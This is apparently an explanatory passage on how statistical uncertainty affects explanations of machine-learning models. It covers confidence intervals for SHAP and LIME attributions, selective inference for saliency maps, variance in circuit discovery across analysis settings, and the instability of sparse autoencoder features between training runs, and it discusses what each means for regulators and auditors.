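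The formula works for averages, but a regulator may want to know whether postcode is among the three largest attributions. Rankings have no such simple formula, so analysts usually use the bootstrap. The analyst picks 200 draws at random from the 200 already recorded, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the ranking from this sample, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and count how often postcode is in the top three. For a numerical quantity, the middle 95% of the recomputed values is the interval. The bootstrap uses only the recorded draws, so if they all came from one trained model, it gives no information about how another model would behave.

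### Changing the background population

Suppose the analyst now compares the applicant with people whose loans the bank approved last year, instead of with all applicants. The model and the applicant stay the same, but the averages change:

| Features known | Average output, all applicants | Average output, approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0.52 |
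| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Postcode's attribution** | **0.15** | **0.06** |

The new value of 0.06 is well below the interval of 0.108 to 0.192 from 200 draws. More draws would not make the two values agree, because the quantity being estimated has changed.

The bank could also compare the applicant only with people from the same postcode, which might sound sensible. Replacing the applicant's postcode with theirs would then change nothing in any draw, so postcode's attribution would be exactly 0, with an interval of zero width, however heavily the model relied on postcode.

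There is no standard background. Sarpong and Commey list several common choices, including a record of all zeros, the population average, random training records and, for images, a blurred copy. An interval is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says which background they used.

### Intervals for KernelSHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP for models whose Shapley values can't be computed exactly by a fast method. It draws random subsets of the features, estimates the model's output with only those features known, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of subsets grows. The original method gave no uncertainty estimate and no guidance on how many subsets to draw. Covert and Lee (2020) added both in *Improving KernelSHAP*.

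Covert and Lee calculate their interval by running several small batches of $m$ subsets each, measuring the variance between the batches' results, and multiplying it by $m/n$ to estimate the variance of the full run of $n$ subsets. This assumes that the variance is proportional to $1/n$. They could prove that only for a modified, unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but they observed the same pattern in the original. In 250 repeated explanations of one prediction about a person's income, variance caused almost all the error in both versions, and the unbiased version was less accurate because its variance was much higher.

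They also proposed stopping once the largest standard error falls below a fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation per draw, the number of draws needed is roughly

$$\hat N = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\hat\phi_{\max} - \hat\phi_{\min}}\right)^2$$

In the loan example, the gap is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. If KernelSHAP's draws also had a standard deviation of 0.30, the suggested threshold of $t = 0.01$ would require 90,000 draws. The rule suits someone who wants to rank the features. A regulator interested only in postcode would do better to set a half-width for postcode and use the earlier formula.

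KernelSHAP needs fewer samples if, whenever it draws a subset of features, it also runs the subset containing all the other features. On four datasets, this pairing cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, with an average of about 9.

In 2021, Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP. Both methods give the regression coefficients a prior probability distribution and update it using the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. This produces a credible interval for each coefficient. An analyst who accepts the prior and the regression's assumptions can say that the coefficient has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% credible interval, which a confidence interval doesn't allow. For LIME, that probability applies to a coefficient of the best simple approximation to the model near one input, which may still describe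 the model poorly.

### Importance across a population

Regulators often care more about how a model treats applicants overall than about how it treats one applicant. The usual summary of a feature's influence is its average absolute SHAP value, which ignores whether the feature pushed each prediction up or down. Ignoring the sign biases the average upward when the individual estimates are noisy. Suppose postcode's true attribution is zero for every applicant, and the software uses 200 draws per applicant as before. The individual estimates scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.021, and their absolute values average about 0.017. Adding more applicants doesn't remove this bias, because the average converges to about 0.017 instead of zero.

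Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address a related bias that arises when the analyst has to estimate the underlying relationship from data. Plugging in a fitted model gives valid intervals only if the model's error shrinks faster than is realistic. They add terms that cancel the leading part of this error, and they smooth the absolute value near zero, where its sharp corner breaks the standard theory. They prove that the corrected estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so ordinary intervals apply. The proof requires that any mixture of two people's records could occur in real data, which rules out cases like the lender with two identical salary columns.

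These intervals also describe how the features relate to the real outcome, such as whether people repay, whereas a regulator usually wants to know how the model uses the features. The fitted model is only a tool for estimating that relationship. Whitehouse and colleagues describe an earlier method by Williamson and Feng (2020) that likewise measures how much each feature contributes to predictive performance in the population, for example to accuracy. If postcode helps to predict repayment, it can have a large importance and a narrow interval even if the bank's own model ignores it.

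*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) derives intervals for the conditional definition and covers the problem of reading many of them at once. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of features. With 40 features, the multiplier in the interval formula rises from 1.96 to 3.23, which makes each interval about 65% wider but keeps the chance that any of the 40 misses its true value to at most 5%.

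In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose a report that looks like an ordinary regression table. They select the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values, fit a linear regression to the model's output using only those features, and list each coefficient with its interval. To test the intervals, they took the inputs of seven real datasets, generated outcomes from a known formula and trained a random forest on each. The intervals contained the reference coefficient 97% to 100% of the time on six datasets, but only 75% on California house prices.

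The intervals could have good coverage even when the regression summarised the model poorly. On data from a power plant, they contained the right coefficient 99% of the time, but the regression explained only about 7% of the variation in the forest's output. A feature can also have a strong effect and a coefficient near zero. If a model favours middle-aged applicants over both the young and the old, age can have a large SHAP importance but no overall slope. When Kim and colleagues used the original outcomes of a bike-rental dataset, 36% of the features SHAP had ranked highest had intervals that included zero. A regulator shouldn't take such an interval as evidence that the model ignores the feature.

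### Retraining the model

If the bank trained its model again on a slightly different set of past loans, the new model would have different attributions. This variation matters if the bank retrains every month and wants the regulator to accept one explanation for every version, but it isn't an error in a claim about the model now in use. Suppose the postcode attributions of retrained models have a standard deviation of 0.04. Two versions could then differ by 0.11, and an interval of ±0.01 around the current version's attribution would not help much in predicting the next version's.

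*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate part of this variation without retraining. A decision tree sends each case to one of its end points, or leaves, and outputs the share of training cases in that leaf that had the outcome. If 20 of 60 cases had it, adding one case with an unknown outcome would put the share between 20/61 and 21/61. The SHAP value is a weighted sum of these shares, so software can quickly find the lowest and highest SHAP values possible after a few such additions, whichever leaves the new cases land in.

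In one example, a decision tree predicted that a patient did not have diabetes. Allowing for two extra records, the size of the attribution ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so either could have mattered more, but both mattered more than age. These ranges are worst cases for a chosen number of extra records, not 95% confidence intervals.

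Zhu and colleagues then retrained their models 100 times on resampled data to test whether the attributions of features with wider ranges also varied more. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, but only between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees. Even the higher correlations show only that the method can identify the less stable features, because ranges that were all ten times too narrow would have given the same results. The method also keeps each tree's structure fixed, although small changes in training data can alter it considerably.

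The attribution for postcode may be especially unstable. Tree-based models tend to give credit to features with many categories, even irrelevant ones, because more categories create more chances for accidental patterns. In a simulation with 5 informative features and 45 irrelevant ones, ordinary SHAP scored a random informative feature above a random irrelevant one 82% of the time. Using the low end of each feature's range of scores raised this only to 83%.

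The intervals described so far cover quite different kinds of variation:

| Interval | Variation it covers | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random draws | Feature orders and background records | The model and the background population |
| Covert and Lee | Feature subsets | The model and the background sample |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Altered copies of the input | The model and the rules for altering inputs |
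| Whitehouse and colleagues | The sample of people, including its effect on the fitted model | The population and the definition of importance |
| Kim and colleagues | The records used for the regression | The model and the selected features |
| Zhu and colleagues | A few extra training cases | The structure of the trees and the background population |

### Testing a region because the map highlighted it

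A doctor or auditor may look at the part of an image that a heatmap highlights and then test whether that part is unusual. An ordinary test will exaggerate the evidence, because the same data determined which part to test. Statisticians call this selection bias, or double-dipping. In an image of pure noise with 100 independent patches, each patch has a 5% chance of looking significant at the usual threshold, so at least one will do so 99.4% of the time. If the heatmap highlights extreme patches, the analyst will end up testing one that looks significant by chance.

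Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, demonstrate the problem on brain scans. They compared the average brightness of a region highlighted by a network trained on the scans with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. They then computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. For one patient without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 to two decimal places, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of a difference. After they corrected for how the region was chosen, it was 0.43, which is no evidence of a difference. For a patient with a tumour, both p-values were 0.00.

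The correction, known as selective inference, compares the observed difference only with cases in which the map would have highlighted the same region. If $Z$ is the difference in units of its standard error and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of values that lead to the same highlighted region, the corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\big(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big)$$

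Suppose the map highlights a region only when the difference is larger than 2 in either direction, and the observed difference is 2.3. The ordinary p-value is 0.02. But differences above 2 occur by chance 4.6% of the time and differences above 2.3 occur 2.1% of the time, so the corrected p-value is about 0.47. A difference of 4 would still be convincing, with a corrected p-value of about 0.001.

Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is difficult for a real network. Miwa and colleagues use the fact that many image networks are piecewise linear, which means their output is made of straight segments joined at kinks. The researchers' software varies the image along a single line and records where the highlighted region changes. In simulations with pure noise, the corrected test raised false alarms at the intended rate of 5%, while the ordinary test exceeded that rate. A Bonferroni correction for every region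 the map could have highlighted also prevented false alarms, but it detected the fewest real differences because it had to account for $2^{256}$ possible regions in an image of 256 pixels.

A common remedy for double-dipping is to choose the hypothesis on one half of the data and test it on the other. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* that this isn't possible for a saliency map, because the map explains a single input. They applied the same selective inference correction to networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Ordinary p-values tended to be small even for recordings with little or no response to the stimulus.

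Both methods assume normally distributed noise, although Nishino and colleagues found that moderate departures from normality did little harm. A more serious limitation for oversight is that the tests concern the input: a small p-value indicates that the highlighted part of the scan differs from a healthy scan, but doesn't establish that the network relied on that part. Nishino and colleagues note that their error guarantee holds however badly the network was trained. This is useful to a neuroscientist looking for real signals, but it also means that passing the test provides little information about the network.

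Selection can affect feature attributions too. Kim and colleagues warn that their intervals do not account for using SHAP to choose the features. A regulator can avoid this problem by deciding to examine a particular feature, such as postcode, before seeing any results, rather than looking through 40 attributions and asking about the largest.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues studied how often different attribution methods agree about the same prediction, and called their finding the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C,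 B, A, E, D, the correlation is exactly 0.5, and the methods disagree about which feature mattered most.

More computation would not resolve most of this disagreement, because the methods estimate different quantities. Even if each method's interval were very narrow, the intervals could still be far apart.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. This is reasonable for the methods in general, but a regulator normally has a specific question, and some methods fit it better than others.

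### Small changes to the input

People also expect an explanation to stay the same after a trivial edit to the text. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested this on 64,800 cases. The researchers used six language models to classify film reviews and news articles. To explain a classification, they removed each word in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. The top word was the one whose removal caused the largest fall. They then edited the text, for instance by swapping letters, deleting words or translating it into German and back, and repeated the analysis.

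Their main measure was the flip rate, the probability that two versions of an analysis lead to different stated conclusions. Here the conclusion is which word mattered most, and the two versions use the original and edited texts.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate when the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
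| Qwen | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

BERT and RoBERTa are older models called encoders, which read a whole text at once and are often used for classification. Qwen and Llama are decoders, which generate text one piece at a time. The decoders' flip rates were 73% lower on average, but every decoder was more than 50 times larger than either encoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of design from the effect of size.

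The flip rate depended heavily on the type of edit. Deleting words gave a flip rate of 83% for encoders and 20% for decoders, while replacing words with synonyms or translating the text back and forth gave 2% to 3% for both. Some of the flips from deletion are legitimate, because Zhang and colleagues deleted up to a fifth of the words, and a correct explanation has to change if the top word is deleted. Others may result from their formula, which compares the position of the top word. Deleting an earlier word could therefore register as a flip even if the same word still ranked highest.

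The size of the gap between encoders and decoders is also open to doubt, because the method picks the leftmost word when several tie for first place. If a model is so confident that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, every word ties, and the method picks the first word both before and after the edit. The explanations of very confident models would then look stable. Zhang and colleagues considered confidence as a possible cause and repeated the analysis on cases where the label stayed the same, but that doesn't rule out ties.

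Another oddity in RoBERTa's results is that it kept the same label in all 10,800 of its edited cases, even though many edits removed or scrambled words. A well-trained classifier might be that robust, but one that had learned nothing and gave every text the same label would produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy figures that would distinguish the two possibilities.

Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. For BERT on long film reviews, the interval runs from 57.4% to 60.7%, about the width that 3,600 independent cases would give. But those cases are 18 edits of each of 200 reviews, and edits of the same review are likely to give similar results. If they always gave the same result, the interval would be about four times as wide. Even that interval would be far above the 16.8% for the smaller Qwen model on the same reviews, so sampling noise can't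 explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues at the business software company Workday write that auditors flagged explanations from encoder models used to screen for human resources and financial compliance risks, because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a warning. They recommend the largest decoders for regulated uses, although these cost about 636 times as much as BERT. They also warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. For example, a method that always named the first word of the text would have a flip rate close to zero under most of these edits.

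## How much accounts of a model's internals vary between analyses

Circuits and sparse autoencoder features also depend on the analyst's settings and sample of inputs, so a second analyst may report different ones for the same model.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. Later components can use the output of earlier ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* counts 156 such components and 32,491 connections between them, called edges, in GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers often use for this work. A circuit is a selection of these edges.

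Suppose a researcher wants to find the edges that make a model choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table", an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026). The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it prefers singular verbs to plural ones.
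2. Run it on the altered sentence and save the signal that each edge carries.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the signal on one edge with the saved one, and record how much the preference changes.
4. Do this for every edge and many pairs of sentences, and average the effects for each edge.
5. Keep the edges with the largest average effects in either direction.

Replacing a signal in this way is called activation patching. Write $Y$ for the model's preference, $m_e$ for the signal that edge $e$ normally carries on sentence $x$, and $m'_e$ for the signal from the altered sentence. The effect of the edge on that sentence is

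$$S_e(x) = Y(x, m'_e) - Y(x, m_e)$$

If the replacement lowers the preference from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect is −0.15.

The choices made at each step can change the result. The researcher could have altered the sentence differently, or replaced the signal with zero or with its average over many sentences, and each option measures the effect of a different change. Exact effects are also slow to compute. Computing them for GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of sentences would take more than 32 million runs. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. EAP estimates the effect of every edge in three passes through the network, but its estimates are poor when the output doesn't change linearly with the signal.

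Averaging over a limited number of sentences adds sampling noise, and the cut-off in the last step can magnify it. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.0100 and 0.0098, and the circuit has room for only one. If both effects vary independently between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.005, a sample of 100 pairs will rank the weaker edge higher 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,400 pairs. Swapping two edges of nearly equal strength does little harm by itself, but a large network can have many edges close to the cut-off.

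### Overlap between repeated analyses

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six distinct edges, so their Jaccard index $J$ is 0.33. This can make the overlap seem smaller than it is, since half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. When two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.5, two thirds of each circuit's edges are also in the other.

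In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the variation at each stage. When they calculated exact effects in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically close to half its mean. When they used EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and used each sample to search for a circuit in GPT-2 Small and in two versions of Llama with about 1 billion parameters. The tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, to complete a year with a later one, and to work out who receives something in a short story. Across models and tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

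The overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, new data changed the circuits less than resampling the old data did. The averages may not be fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues left the verb task out of the paraphrasing experiment.

Changing the settings had a much larger effect. On the year task, the researchers compared seven combinations of settings in one of the Llama models. The most typical circuit had 28 edges, while another combination produced a circuit with 10. The two shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their performance gave no reason to prefer either one. On the story task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of inputs, so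 neither explained much of the model's behavior.

Some variation between inputs comes from the model itself and would remain even with better measurement. For example, if an edge has an effect of 0.2 on half the sentences and none on the rest, its standard deviation equals its mean. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in the verb task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence wording. They overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no edges in common across groups. A circuit averaged over both wordings might not describe how the model handles either one, and nobody can list every way of wording a task.

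They also introduced CEAP, a method that reduces the noise from approximation. EAP-IG, a common refinement of EAP, averages the slope at several points between the altered and original inputs. CEAP gives more weight to the stretches where the edge's signal changes most. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. This helps with resampling, but it doesn't make differently worded sentences use the same circuit.

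### One model under thousands of settings

A regulator would probably read a written conclusion rather than a list of edges, and two different circuits might support the same conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale tested whether they do by turning circuits into the kind of statements a company might include in the technical documentation the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The model was GPT-2 Small, and its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

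Mahale varied seven choices: how to score edges, what to replace a signal with, how to alter the sentence, how to judge a circuit, where to set the size threshold, how to word the prompts, and which random seed to use to pick the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main experiment. A fixed program then labelled each circuit by where in the network it was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and by its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

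One of the scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the experiment produced 7,561 statements.

Mahale calculated the flip rate over all pairs of specifications. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if six of ten specifications lead to "early layers" and four to "late layers", the flip rate is $1 - (30 + 12)/90$, or 53%.

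The flip rate across Mahale's 7,561 statements was 73.2%. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. These accounts of the same behaviour in the same model contradict each other. A company that preferred one of them could choose settings that produce it and cite published work for every choice.

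Vaguer wording made the statements more consistent, but not enough. Mahale also wrote statements for people affected by a decision, and the simplest version had only two possible forms. It still changed from one to the other in 39.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance if both forms were equally common.

The next table shows how far the flip rate falls when every analyst has to make the same choice.

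| Choice that all analysts share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to judge a circuit | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of a signal | 70.1% |
| How to score edges | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| How to alter the sentence | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The seed determined which prompts the analysis used, and an ordinary confidence interval would cover only that source of variation. Changing the seed made almost no difference, so an analyst who reported only that interval would have missed nearly all the disagreement between analyses.

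Circuit size made the largest difference. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and about 87% of the "distributed, early layers" statements came from circuits with at least 5,000. A circuit that large probably includes most of the network's components, so saying that it is in the early layers isn't very informative. Much of the contradiction between the top two statements therefore comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones.

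Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. If one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as another, the index cannot exceed 0.04, even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Based on the sizes Mahale lists, about 47% of pairs differ by at least this much.

The flip rate of 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%) is a fairer measure of disagreement about location. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the search does find something. However, the 27.1% is lowered by the two largest sizes, at which every circuit led to the same statement. For statements that mentioned both location and size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at every circuit size up to 2,000 edges, a range in which people are more likely to be able to read the circuits.

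This experiment covered only one small model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, but has not yet done so. The threshold rule also discarded specifications unevenly. It rejected 0.3% of those that judged a circuit by how much performance fell without it, but 78% of those that judged a circuit by how well it performed alone. As a result, one of the four ways of judging circuits supplied 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%. A different rule could have raised or lowered the flip rate.

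### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can have different edges and still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence: after "A B C D" and some other words, the model sees "A B C" again and should predict "D". The researchers sorted words by how often they occurred in the models' training data and searched for circuits using rarer and more common words. Three samples from each of five sets of words gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

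Makou and colleagues found that two circuits from the same set of words overlapped by 0.795 on average in the smallest model but 0.385 in the largest. The circuits still worked about equally well, and a circuit found with one sample kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on another sample of the same kind. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to produce almost all of the performance. When the researchers replaced a model's internal activity on one set of words with its activity on another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in those four models.

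They attribute this to a network having several routes for the same information. ACDC, the software they used, removes edges one at a time whenever doing so barely changes the output, so it has to keep one route and discard others. Small differences in the data can determine which route it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests correctly distinguished the circuits.

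In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

Mahale argues that the circuits did not behave alike. If they had been interchangeable, the flip rate would mostly reflect which of several equivalent circuits the software had kept. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60.3% of the time, compared with about 59.7% expected for circuits with the same accuracies and unrelated errors. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

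This reply is weaker than it looks. The least accurate circuits got about 51% of examples right, which is close to choosing at random between the two names in the story, and two circuits that choose at random shouldn't agree more often than chance. Kappa was also low for the larger circuits, which were up to 95% accurate, but circuits that are nearly always right make few errors to compare.

The same calculation weakens part of the opposing case. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, so pairs with unrelated errors would have agreed about as often, on roughly 79% to 92% of examples. The evidence from moving circuits between samples and swapping internal activity is more persuasive.

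Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method and settings fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the settings. Circuits from repeated samples may well be interchangeable even if circuits from different settings are not. Either way, a claim that the behaviour is in the late layers is unreliable if an equally good circuit runs through the early ones.

*CircuitSteer* (2026), which describes a method for changing a model's behaviour, reports a similar result from Gemma-2-2B. Circuits from two samples of examples had an average overlap of 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. But the adjustments to the model's activity that the researchers derived from those circuits were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles). The method averages over many features, so individual edges make little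 difference.

How a researcher tests a circuit can matter as much as how they find it. A strict test keeps only the selected edges working. A looser and more common test also keeps every edge leaving any component that has at least one selected edge. For one set of edges in the largest Pythia model, the looser test gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than the strict test. An overseer who reads that a circuit accounts for nearly all of a behaviour needs to know which test the developer used.

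### Circuits with a stability guarantee

As one remedy, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of voting to provide a mathematical guarantee.

Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the final circuit if the runs include it more than a fraction $\tau$ of the time, after an allowance for sampling error. It stays out if they exclude it that consistently, and otherwise the procedure gives no verdict. With 99.9% confidence, no verdict would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples, where

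$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings for images are $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which give $r = 1$. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would give $r = 59$, but the search would then need a large dataset to have enough left to work with.

Removing unstable components also made the circuits smaller and, for an image classifier, more accurate. Anani and colleagues measured how often a circuit for one image class still recognised images of that class. Certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary ones, and were about half the size. For the story task in GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one had 58% fewer edges. Because the software can reuse calculations between runs, the whole procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

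The guarantee covers much less variation than a second analyst would introduce. A bootstrap sample of 100 examples leaves out about 37 of the originals, far more than the one change the default setting covers. The procedure also fixes the scoring method, the replacement signal and the way of judging a circuit, and choices like these caused most of the disagreement in Mahale's experiment. Nor does the guarantee show that a circuit is correct, since a stable circuit, like a stable attribution, can be wrong.

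*CIRCUS* (2026) instead applies voting to some of the analyst's choices. Its software scores the edges once, prunes the resulting graph under many thresholds, and keeps only the edges that survive every time. The result is less sensitive to the choice of any one threshold, but it still depends on the choice of scoring method.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. Training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features from two training runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the features and between the directions that reconstruct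 the activity.

Two training runs of an autoencoder with about 33,000 features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two training runs of a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features, on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared only once could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. If a developer's autoencoder has no feature for deception, another training run might still find one.

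Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the earlier figures, but they used another model, a smaller autoencoder and a looser rule that compared only the reconstruction directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many features it allowed to be active at once:

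| Type | Active features | Variation in activity reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, while the other two types select active features by different rules. The ReLU version was the most stable but reproduced less of the model's activity. A developer could therefore improve a stability score by using an autoencoder that captures less of that activity.

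Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features mattered little individually. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This low average importance is less reassuring if an auditor is looking for rare but serious behaviour. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of text, such as particular strings of letters. They were more reproducible as a group, because although their individual directions varied between runs, together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. An auditor could use such a region as evidence even when the individual features are unreliable.

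More training data makes an autoencoder's features more stable, but the autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well long before its features stabilise. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

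The number of active features can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. All of these autoencoders had trained on 1 billion tokens. The researchers could also predict from a single run which features were stable. Their prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. That could help an auditor who can't train several autoencoders, although the test covered only new seeds, not other changes in the analysis.

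A feature can also fail to respond to a reworded text even without any retraining. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took texts that activated a feature and measured how often it stayed active on paraphrases. As they enlarged a TopK autoencoder and let more features be active at once, this rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare features, but only from 99.8% to 95.6% for common ones. A separate experiment showed that the drop came from the number of features active at once, not the total number. With more features active, rare ones were more often so close to the cut-off that a small change in wording could push them below it.

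Huang and colleagues used a training method that penalises such changes, which raised the figure for rare features by about 9 percentage points. They counted a feature as rare if it was active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and excluded rarer ones. If a feature labelled "deception" behaved like the rare features in their largest autoencoder, it would be inactive on about four in ten paraphrases of a text that had activated it.

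## Tests against systems that have learned nothing

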